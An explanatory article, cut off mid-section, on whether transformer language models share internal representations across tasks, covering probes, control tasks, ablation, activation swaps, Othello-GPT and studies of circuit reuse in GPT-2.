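# Whether neural network representations are shared across tasks or tied to particular outputs

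## What would it mean for a network to share a representation across tasks?

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are learned from examples. To turn an input into an output, the network computes intermediate numbers. A representation is a pattern in these intermediate numbers that carries information later computation can use. For example, a pattern might indicate that a passage is in Spanish or that the country in question is France. A task is a mapping from inputs to required outputs, such as naming a country's capital or continuing a text.

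Large language models perform many tasks with a single set of weights. A model might compute a fact about the input once and use it for several tasks, or it might compute the same fact through a separate mechanism for each task. A representation is shared if the computations for several tasks causally depend on it. An output-tied representation affects only one kind of output, even if its content would be useful for others.

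If tasks share a representation, a model's behaviour on familiar tasks is some guide to its behaviour on a new one, and a monitor that tracks the representation inside the network covers everything that depends on it. A monitor built on one task may miss the same content in another if each task has its own representation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists both prediction in unseen situations and monitoring for dangerous cognition among the goals of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside trained networks.

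### Inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the model holds a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is tiny, each vector has 768 numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, or stages of computation, and the numbers at any stage are the network's activations. Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block transforms the vector at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. A component is any such part of the network, whether a head, an MLP block or a single neuron.

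The layers connect in an unusual way, and it matters for everything that follows. A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. The vector that reaches a given layer at token position i is therefore a running total, which Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes as

x_i = emb(t_i) + pos(i) + Σ Δ_c(i)

Here emb(t_i) is the starting vector for the token, pos(i) marks its position, and each Δ_c(i) is what one earlier component c added. This running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. So layer 20 can use what layer 3 wrote without the layers in between having to pass it along.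 After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

A feature is a direction in activation space that represents one property or concept. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Features seldom correspond to single neurons, and most neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several kinds of thing. A circuit is the set of components that researchers have found to cause a given behaviour.

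A probe is a simple model that a researcher trains to predict a property from the network's internal activity. Ablation means removing or neutralising a component or a direction to see what the network can no longer do. In a swap, the researcher replaces one value of an internal variable with another and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, describe a common way to do this. The researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and stores its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is". The researcher then repeats the Germany prompt, but replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the France prompt. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carried the relevant information and the model was using it.

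Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a narrower set of data. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. Two networks that both place France near Belgium and far from Japan will tend to score high, even if none of their individual activation values match.

### Two networks with the same answers

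Two hypothetical small networks each take the name of a country and a question asking for either its capital or the language people speak there. The name can be worded in different ways, so "France" and "the French Republic" should both lead to Paris for the first question and French for the second.

In the first network, which we can call the hub network, an early layer maps any wording of the country's name to the same vector and writes that vector to the residual stream. Two later layers read the vector. One maps it to the country's capital and the other to its language, and the question determines which result reaches the output.

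The other is the two-path network. It has one lookup path from names to capitals and another from names to languages, in different components. Each path has its own internal code for the country, and the two codes lie along different directions. In symbols, with z for the step that identifies the country:

- hub network: capital = c(z(name)), language = l(z(name))
- two-path network: capital = c(z₁(name)), language = l(z₂(name))

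The two networks give identical outputs for every name and every question, so they compute the same function, and no test of their outputs can tell them apart. They differ only in the steps they use to compute it.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", build their definition on the same thought. They treat a network as a function that factors through an intermediate space, and they look for the model of the world in that space, whatever the accuracy of the outputs. Their example is a program that predicts tic-tac-toe boards from a table of move sequences. It could be perfect, and calling it a model of the game would still be unhelpful. (Whether an internal state that passes their conditions would also count as a belief is a further question, and a philosophical one.)

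Two networks can produce the same output but differ in their internal organisation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, so a researcher can plot any hidden neuron's activity across all pixels as an image. One network came from Picbreeder, an open-ended evolutionary search. The other learned to reproduce the finished picture by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The neuron images differed dramatically between the two networks. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured", meaning that the information behind a single concept is split into disconnected pieces that are used separately in different contexts.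 They hypothesise that large language models also have fractured representations, but networks that each draw one picture are weak evidence about models that write prose.

### Four senses of sharing

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a field that has moved from asking whether a network encodes a property, to asking whether a component causes a behaviour, to asking which algorithm links input and behaviour. Claims about sharing come in similarly different strengths, and people often make the stronger claim on evidence for a weaker one. Applied to the country example, there are four:

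1. The information is decodable. A probe can recover the country from the network's activity, whichever question the network is answering.
2. The tasks use the same components. Ablating those components damages the answers to both questions.
3. The tasks read one variable. A single swap, France for China, changes every answer to the right one for China.
4. Learning carries over. A change that the network learns through one task reaches the others.

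A probe can decode the same information during two tasks even when the tasks share no internal components. Suppose that both paths in the two-path network run on every input and the question only selects which result is output. A probe trained while the network answers language questions will easily find the country, but it may find it in the capital path, which has no influence on the answers to those questions. The same probe will also work during capital questions. It detects that the information is present but does not test whether later computation uses it. CKA has the same limitation. If the two paths happen to arrange countries in the same pattern, each in its own set of directions, the CKA score between them can be 1 even though neither path uses any of the other's activations.

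Common components do not imply a common variable either. Suppose both lookup tables in the two-path network were in one MLP block. Ablating the block would remove both answers, so by that test the tasks share their machinery. But suppose the block writes two numbers into the residual stream, p from the capital table and q from the language table. Both are +1 for France and −1 for China. The layer that produces capitals reads only p, and the layer that produces languages reads only q. If a researcher sets p to −1 during a run about France, the network gives Beijing as the capital but still gives French as the language, so p and q are separate variables even though one block computes both.

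This is also why researchers learn more from a swap than from an ablation. An ablation shows that something broke, but with a swap researchers can predict exactly which wrong answer should appear. Noise is very unlikely to produce Beijing, Chinese and Asia in response to three different questions about France.

Swaps can also mislead, because one that covers too much makes two variables look like one. If we set p and q to −1 together, the two-path network gives Beijing and Chinese, just as the hub network would. In the extreme case, copying the whole residual stream from a run about China into a run about France with the same question would change every answer in any network. A less obvious case is taking the average difference between France activity and China activity and calling it "the country direction". In the two-path network, that difference contains both codes, so swapping along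 it flips both answers. A convincing demonstration therefore needs a narrow swap, and ideally also a failed search for a narrower one that changes only one answer. The hub network has no such narrower swap, because it has a single number z in place of p and q.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment very close to the toy swap, run on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers replaced France with China inside the model, applying the identical change to prompts about the capital, the language and the continent, and all three answers became China's. The swap touched only the span of two directions, one for each country's name, within what the paper calls the J-space (roughly, activity that disposes the model to say particular words), so it was much narrower than copying the whole stream. In another experiment, the model was given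 a Spanish passage, and the researchers swapped Spanish for French. This changed its answers to questions that depended on the passage's language, such as naming a famous author in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. A variable can therefore feed several tasks but not another that plainly needs the same information, so calling it shared only means that it is shared among particular tasks.

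Even in the hub network, what the network learns on one task may not transfer to another. Suppose it was never trained on "the Hexagon", a nickname French people sometimes use for France, and someone fine-tunes it on examples showing that the capital of the Hexagon is Paris. Training could change the early layer so that "the Hexagon" produces the vector for France. The network would then also answer "French" when asked for the Hexagon's language, with no further examples. But training could equally build a shortcut from the words "the Hexagon" straight to "Paris", bypassing the country vector. Both solutions fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. With the shortcut, both tasks still read the same country variable and every swap on ordinary country names still works, but the network can use the nickname only to answer questions about capitals.

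The two-path network has fewer ways to carry a correction over, because a correction inside one path cannot reach the other. The correction would have to happen before the paths divide, for instance in the starting vector for the nickname. Successful carry-over alone therefore does not prove that there is a hub further in. Kumar and colleagues give the equivalent case for skills. If separate modules do arithmetic for calculus and for physics, a better method of arithmetic learned in calculus will not help with physics.

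Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, writes that "modularity in the forward pass does not imply modularity in the backward pass." The forward pass computes the output from the input, and the backward pass works out how to adjust each weight during training. Park trained small transformers on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, then introduced 100 invented cities by fine-tuning on one task at a time. Cities introduced through a task about angles became usable in the other tasks to a significant degree, while cities introduced through a task about distances were usable only for distances. The evidence that the original network had one map of the world comes from probes and CKA, without swaps, and Park calls the findings correlational. The experiment therefore shows that information can be decodable without new learning carrying over to other tasks.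 It is plausible, but not established, that the network had a common variable that the learning process did not use.

### What the residual stream allows

Every layer in a transformer reads from and adds to the same stream, so the hub arrangement needs no extra connections. One layer can write the country to the stream, and any number of later layers can read it. This does not mean that everything in the stream is shared across tasks.

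A later component can't always pick up information that is in the stream. To read from the stream, a component multiplies it by a fixed matrix of weights, which responds to some directions and not to others. If an earlier component adds a vector w, and a later neuron reads along the direction r, the neuron receives the dot product r·w, which is zero when the two are at right angles. A probe would find the information in the stream, but that neuron would get no input from it. Attention heads work in small subspaces, often 64 or 128 dimensions of a much larger stream, and Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can easily write to disjoint subspaces and never interact. The stream can therefore hold both codes of the two-path network side by side indefinitely.

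Limited space in the residual stream may push networks to share one representation across tasks. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so separate copies for each task would seem wasteful. But the stream can hold far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions, with a little interference between them, so separate copies may be less wasteful than they seem, and the architecture alone does not determine whether a network shares representations.

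What one can do is inspect the trained weights and see which components are in a position to read which others. Wang does this for whole models. If W is the matrix through which one component writes and R the matrix through which a later one reads, their coupling is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 when everything the writer produces is perpendicular to everything the reader responds to, and it can never exceed 1. For a pair of single neurons it reduces to the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. Between randomly oriented components C² averages 1/d, with d the number of dimensions in the stream, which puts chance at a C of roughly 0.036 in GPT-2 small.

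In seven models with up to 6.9 billion weights, Wang found 70–89% of head pairs far from chance. Many pairs were strongly coupled, while others overlapped less than randomly oriented heads would. Training therefore separates some heads as well as connecting others, so a later head's access to an earlier head's output has to be checked for each pair. Wang notes that the map shows which channels the weights permit, not which ones the model uses on a given input. The strength of a coupling therefore doesn't show how many tasks use it.

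*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) describes a channel between attention heads in GPT-2 small and identifies the information it carries. Given a sentence in which John and Mary go to the store and John gives a drink to someone, the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had established that certain "inhibition" heads steer a later "mover" head away from the repeated name, so that it copies the other one. Merullo and colleagues split each head's weight matrices into separate directions and found that most of this signal ran through one or two of them. Deleting the most strongly coupled direction from one head generally cut the mover head's preference for the right name by 7–14%. They then replaced a head's output with a multiple of one such vector, and by varying the multiple they could make the mover head avoid either the first name or the second. The signal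 encodes position in the sentence and contains no information about which names are involved.

Merullo and colleagues also computed the coupling score for whole heads, but the scores were mostly noise, and pairs known to interact scored no higher than random pairs. Wang compares each pair with its own chance level and reports that the strongest whole-head couplings recover the known circuits for copying repeated sequences. The two results concern partly different connections. A low whole-head score is probably weak evidence that two heads are unconnected, because a working channel can occupy a single direction in a 768-dimensional space.

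More than one task relies on this mechanism, even though it is low-dimensional. It also helps GPT-2 small recall items from a list, where a three-dimensional subspace marks each item's position. When the list gets long, the items crowd together in that subspace and the model starts to copy the wrong one.

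## Does a successful probe show that other tasks could use the information?

A successful probe shows only that other tasks could use the information in principle. A probe succeeds when a simple function of the network's activity predicts some property, and a later layer could compute the same function. This doesn't show that any later layer does so, and since about 2019 researchers have repeatedly found cases where none seems to.

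### What a linear probe measures

To train a probe, a researcher runs the network on labelled inputs and stores the activation vector h from a chosen layer. The network's own weights stay fixed. Suppose the property is a word's part of speech, with 45 possible tags such as plural noun. The linear probe that Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained for this computes

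probabilities = softmax(Ah + b)

The matrix A has one row for each of the 45 tags, so Ah + b gives one score per tag, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only A and b. The probe's accuracy is the share of words it tags correctly in sentences it wasn't trained on. This number means little until we compare it with the accuracy of always guessing the most common tag.

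Researchers prefer linear probes because a linear probe, like a transformer component, reads the residual stream through a fixed matrix. If a linear probe works, a later component with the right weights could read the property in one step. If only a more complex probe works, a later layer might need a lot of computation before it could use the property.

*Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several sciences use the word "representation", separates two meanings of "usable". Information may be in a format that a simple decoder could read, or it may actually be available to the processes that would need it. A brain area can hold a signal that a simple decoder could read but that never reaches any other area. Similarly, in a transformer that reads from left to right, layer 10 and every earlier word have no access to a vector at layer 20, and only the step that scores the next token can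 use a vector at the last layer.

The format can also vary with context. In *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024) probed 12 language models for what a character in a story believes. Changes to the prompt that left its meaning alone could still lower the probes' accuracy. A property that is easy to read in one kind of prompt may therefore be harder to read in another, which is bad news for any task that comes with its own style of prompt. (Probes for whether a statement is true run into the same difficulty.)

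### Did the probe find the property or learn it?

A probe for parts of speech could score well even if the network had computed nothing about grammar. The activation vector for a word nearly always reveals which word it is, so with enough training data the probe could memorise each word's part of speech, such as determiner for "the" and adverb for "quickly".

Hewitt and Liang measured this with control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "cat" might always count as an adverb. No rule of English predicts these tags, and a probe can get them right only by memorising them. They then defined

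selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (or selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its extra capacity mostly helped it memorise the random tags. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that it makes individual words easier to identify.

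Pimentel and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that a control task forces a word such as "love" to be always a noun or always a verb, which makes pure memorisation the best strategy and the task unlike real language. Selectivity, the measure based on control tasks, also seems misleading in one case from *Probing via Prompting* (2022). A prompt-based probing method scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite conclusion. This conflict arises because control tasks attribute success on random tags to the probe alone, when the representation may be supplying much of what the probe needs.

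*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. Recent work tends to design the control around a specific shortcut in the data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when a researcher patches them in. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so position in the chain alone could let a probe score well. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers the paper concentrates on still beat that control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. Bortoletto and colleagues ran a simpler check with random labels, and their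 belief probes fell to chance.

Even a highly selective probe leaves open whether the network uses the property.

### Information the task never needed

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built tasks in which a particular property could not help. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and for one version they kept only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgement. They then probed the networks for tense, using ordinary sentences, some in the past tense and some not. In one network, an older design that reads text word by word, the probe reached 82.8%, where guessing gives 50%. When the same design was trained on an equal amount of ordinary data, in which tense varied, the probe reached 82.9%.

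Much of this information came from the word vectors the networks started with, which an earlier training process had produced and which already contained a good deal about tense. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors, accuracy in the same network fell to about 63%, again with almost no difference between past-tense data and varied data. Li and colleagues include a related check in their definition of a world model, which counts as "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. Statistics about which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of the world, so probes that recover city coordinates may partly be recovering information that was in the input.

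A probe can detect information that is irrelevant to the task a network was trained on. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. Although the c had nothing to do with the answer, a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states kept less of this irrelevant information. Millière and Buckner illustrate the point with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word.

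These networks were small by current standards, so their percentages should not be assumed to hold for a large language model, but the logic still applies. It also means that information unused in one task remains available for another. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge that probes can be informative when someone plans to reuse a representation for something new. A probe is a sensible first test of what a task could use, but finding out what the network does use requires changing something inside it.

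### Removing the property

*Amnesic Probing*, by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), uses probes to remove information from a model's representations. The method trains a linear probe for a property, deletes the directions the probe relied on, and repeats this with new probes until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. The researchers applied this to the last layer of BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts individual words in a sentence, and passed the altered vectors to the step that predicts the word. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

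With nothing deleted, BERT named the word correctly about 94% of the time. Accuracy was this high because the word was visible in the input in this version of the experiment.

| Property | Directions deleted | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | Word accuracy after deletion | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
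| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Part of speech is the clearest case of a probe finding information that word prediction also uses. Deleting it lowered word prediction accuracy by over 30 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by less than 5. Phrase boundaries are the clearest counterexample, because the probe found them easily but word prediction improved very slightly without them. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because deleting them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and the random control did nearly as much damage.

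Elazar and colleagues also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance. Six properties are too few to establish the absence of a correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries alone refutes the idea that a good probe implies use. However, when the researchers hid the word from BERT, as in its original training, deleting phrase boundaries did lower performance by about 1 point. The method also tests only what happens after the deletion, so BERT may well have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer needed them at the end. Finally, the deletion removes only what a linear probe can find, so a later nonlinear computation might still recover some of the property.

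### Three conditions for a representation

What would be enough, then? Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and gives each a test that a researcher could run. Cut the network at some layer, so that the earlier part turns an input s into a vector h(s) and the later part turns h(s) into an output. The pattern of these vectors over a task's inputs represents a property if it meets these conditions:

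1. Information. The pattern carries information about the property. The test is a probe, with a suitable control.
2. Use. The network uses that information to perform the task. The test is to ablate it: remove what the later part could decode about the property, leave the vector otherwise unchanged, and see whether performance drops.
3. Misrepresentation. The vector can be wrong about the property for a particular input. The tests are to modify the vector so that the later part treats the input as having a different label, and to correct vectors that carry the wrong one.

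Harding illustrates the need for the third condition with a hypothetical mistake. BERT, trained to judge grammar, rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and someone suggests that it misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if the network's internal state can misrepresent the word. If the explanation is right, changing only the state for "waltzes" from verb to noun should make BERT accept the sentence.

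*Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts something close to the first two conditions but rejects the third, arguing that misrepresentation does not explain anything by itself. It also argues that a general account should not tie representation to a particular task, as Harding does.

Because use is tied to a particular task, we can test it separately for each task, which helps when studying sharing. But passing the use test for two tasks does not establish that they share a representation. Removing all information about the country from the two-path network would make both tasks fail, even though each task uses its own code.

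### Othello-GPT

The best-known case in which a probe led to a change in a model's behaviour involves a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colour of every disc, which can change from move to move.

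Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network learned to predict the next move from a list of the squares played so far, without being given the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers then trained another copy without the quarter of games that opened on one particular square out of the four possible first moves. That copy still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time in ordinary play, so memorized games can't explain its accuracy.

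They next trained probes to report whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong, not much better than their lowest error of 26.7% on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the seventh layer. The same kind of probe never got below 25.4% on an untrained network, so the probe alone was not reconstructing the board from the move list.

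Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the network does represent the board linearly. They trained their probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe can fail simply because the researcher chose the wrong labels. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc is black when m × t = +1. Even if a network stored m and t along two separate directions, a linear probe for "black" would fail, because no linear function of m and t gives their product.

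To test whether the network uses the board information their probe found, Li and colleagues edited the network's internal representation of the board. They adjusted the activations at the latest move until the probe's output for one square changed from white to black. Editing one layer was not enough, because later layers also draw on earlier activations that still encode the old board, so they repeated the adjustment at every layer from a chosen starting point to the end. The network's predictions then shifted to the moves that would be legal on the edited board. Nanda and colleagues, who used linear probes, could make such edits by adding a vector to the activations.

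This comes close to meeting all three of Harding's conditions. A probe can decode the board, editing the represented board changes the predictions in the expected way, and an edited state in effect misrepresents the game so far. But in their later paper on world models, Li and colleagues cite evidence that the same network also relies on brittle rules of thumb. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, by Yuan and Søgaard (2025), extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and found that they learned very similar board features.

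Othello-GPT, however, only predicts the next move, so the edits show that the network uses a decodable board but can't show that several tasks use the same one. Yuan and Søgaard found similarity between different networks trained on one game, which is different from one network sharing a representation across tasks. To test sharing, someone would have to give the network a second task, such as naming the player with more discs, and check that one edit changed both answers correctly. The edit would also need to be narrower than one that adjusts every later layer until the probe's output matches the intended board.

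### When an intervention misleads

Interventions have a weakness of their own: they can create an effect through a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this in a network small enough to check by hand. It has three hidden units, and a version with convenient numbers looks like this for an input x:

- h₁ = x, with no connection to the output
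- h₂ = 0 for every input, although the output would respond to it
- h₃ = x, which the output copies

Suppose the output is 2h₂ + h₃. Since h₂ is normally 0, only h₃ affects the output. The hidden state is (1, 0, 1) in a run with x = 1 and (−1, 0, −1) in a run with x = −1. A swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the first run's component in that direction to match the second run's. The first run's state becomes (0, −1, 1) and its output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1, which is the answer for the second input. By the usual standard the swap is a complete success, but it worked by using the variation in h₁, which has no connection to the output, to push h₂ to a value it never takes in normal operation.

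Makelov and colleagues suggest two checks. The first is to split the direction into a part that can affect the output and a part that can't, then repeat the swap with only the part that can. In the toy network, that means swapping h₂, which is zero in both runs, so the effect disappears. The second is to measure how much the activations ordinarily vary along each part. If the part that can affect the output hardly varies, it is dormant, and the swap has probably activated it.

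Researchers dispute how often this happens in real models. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that explanations most researchers would accept can also count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov's group trained and evaluated its directions. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) provide evidence on a wider version of the problem. They study distributed alignment search, a method that learns which direction to swap to produce a desired output. As a baseline, they swap the entire state, which involves no learning.

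To first order, a change Δ in the state moves the output by w·Δ, where w records how sensitive the output is to each dimension. If we split Δ into two perpendicular parts, their effects add up:

w·Δ = w·Δ₁ + w·Δ₂

Swapping the entire last state before the output has the same effect, T, as replacing the input. In a small Qwen model, swapping only one learned direction had an effect of 3.0T on a task about film reviews, so the rest of the state must contribute roughly −2T. The learned direction has a larger effect because it leaves out this opposing part of the state, not because it is a purer version of the concept.

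Most of the excess came from the training objective. The usual objective rewards a bigger effect, and when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to aim for T instead, the effect was close to T across fourteen models. That fits Wu's criticism of training better than the idea that swaps in general are untrustworthy. But Tanyel and Ayvaz also found places in the network where a learned direction changed the answer even though swapping the whole state had no significant effect. A researcher who looked only at the learned direction would conclude that the network uses information there.

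A search for a direction that changes the answers to two tasks may find one that combines two separate codes, as the averaged country direction does in the two-path network. It is safer to fit the direction on one task, test it on another, and check that swapping the whole state at the same place affects both tasks.

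## Do different tasks run through the same parts of a network?

Different tasks often run through the same parts of a network, but the amount of overlap depends on what counts as a part. Even unrelated tasks share many attention heads and MLP blocks, but most of the overlap disappears when researchers compare single neurons. These comparisons don't establish whether the tasks share a representation, because the same part may carry different information in each task.

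### Names and colours

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks that look unrelated. The first, indirect object identification, is the task from the John and Mary example. In this paper's version, Matthew and Robert had fun at school, and the prompt stops after "Robert gave a ring to", so the answer is "Matthew". In the second, the coloured objects task, the prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table and ends with a question about the pencil's colour. A solved example with other objects comes first, so that the model continues with a colour.

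The model was GPT-2 Medium, the next size up from GPT-2 Small. In the name task, it ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. In the colour task, it always produced one of the three colours on the table, but the right one only 49.6% of the time.

Merullo and colleagues traced both circuits with path patching, a more precise kind of swap. If we replace one head's output with its output from a different prompt, the change can affect every later component, so we can't tell which connection mattered. Path patching sends the replacement only to a chosen destination, such as a later head or the final scores, and keeps the other heads at their original values. They began with the heads that directly affect the final scores and worked backwards to the earlier heads that affect those heads.

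Kevin Wang and colleagues first described the circuit for names in GPT-2 small in 2022. Duplicate-token and induction heads first detect that "Robert" has appeared before. Mover heads copy whichever token they attend to, and inhibition heads make them attend less to "Robert". GPT-2 Medium also has a "negative mover" head, which attends to "Robert" and lowers its score directly.

The circuit for colours starts and ends with mostly the same heads. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has appeared before, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. In between, "content gatherer" heads replace the inhibition heads. They bring information about the question, mainly the words "pencil" and "color", to the last position, which directs the mover heads towards the right colour. In the other task, the repeated word directs the mover heads away from a wrong answer. When the researchers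 blocked attention from the last position to the question, accuracy on the colour task fell to 35%, close to a random choice among three colours.

If each circuit includes the 2% most important heads at each stage, the two circuits contain 32 different heads in total and share 25 of them, or 78%. Two random sets of the same size from the model's 384 heads would share about two. Three inhibition heads and the negative mover appear only in the circuit for names, and three content gatherers appear only in the circuit for colours.

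Merullo and colleagues used an intervention to test whether the heads interact in the same way in both tasks, which a count of heads doesn't show. The three inhibition heads are active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours and, on balance, slightly hurt performance. The researchers forced these heads and the negative mover to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

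That jump is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers had to know the right answer to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover lowers the score of anything it attends to, so aiming it at the wrong colours would help almost any network. Redirecting it alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Redirecting only the inhibition heads is more informative, because it raised accuracy to 81.5% and their direct effect on the output is too small to explain this. As expected from the circuit for names, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The link between inhibition and mover heads therefore works for colours as well as names, even though GPT-2 Medium doesn't use it well for colours.

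It is unclear why it doesn't. Merullo and colleagues speculate that information about which object the question concerns arrives too late for the inhibition heads to use. The content gatherers are in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads are in layers 12 and 13, so an inhibition head may run before the content gatherers have finished collecting the information it needs.

### Counting, months and editing strings

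We might expect more overlap between obviously similar tasks. *Interpreting Shared Circuits for Ordered Sequence Prediction in a Large Language Model* (Lan and Barez, 2023) examines how GPT-2 small continues sequences of numerals, number words and months. The sequences appear among other words. For example, a series of sentences mentions people born in February, March and April, and the model has to supply the next month.

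To find each circuit, they removed one component at a time, replacing its activity with its average activity on scrambled sequences such as "8 1 4". They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct next item to a repeat of the last one, and left the component out if the model kept at least 80% of its original preference. All three circuits included the same three important heads, in layers 4, 7 and 9, and the circuit for number words contained almost all of the circuit for numerals.

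Lan and Barez then ran each task with only one circuit intact. The table shows the remaining preference for the correct item as a percentage of the full model's preference.

| Circuit left intact | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 81% | 48% | 114% |
| Number words | 87% | 81% | 104% |
| Months | 44% | 32% | 80% |
| Indirect object identification | −7% | −16% | −9% |

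One task's circuit can be enough for another task without the reverse being true. With only the numerals circuit, GPT-2 small continues months better than the full model does, but with only the months circuit, it continues numerals much worse than the full model. (A score above 100% is possible because some of the removed components work against the right answer.) The circuit for names is useless for all three sequence tasks, which suggests that the overlap among their circuits has something to do with sequences. Lan and Barez also report that several slightly different circuits perform about equally well on a task, so exactly which components belong to any one circuit shouldn't be treated as very important.

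Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025), in *Circuit Compositions*, extended the comparison to tasks that can be combined, identifying circuits for ten operations that edit strings of symbols. Circuits for similar operations shared many components, and a circuit for one operation could partly reproduce the model's behaviour on another. The researchers could also combine circuits with set operations (a union, for instance, keeps every component that is in either circuit) to represent more complex abilities. This result would be surprising if each operation used its own separate components with incompatible inputs and outputs. However, the operations all came from a single artificial grammar, which is close to an ideal setting for reuse.

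### What happens when researchers ablate the wrong circuit?

Two tasks may use the same component because the model solves them in the same way, or because it needs that component for every task. We need to compare unrelated tasks to separate these explanations. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, a multiple-choice task about copying colours, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a school science exam. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion weights, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

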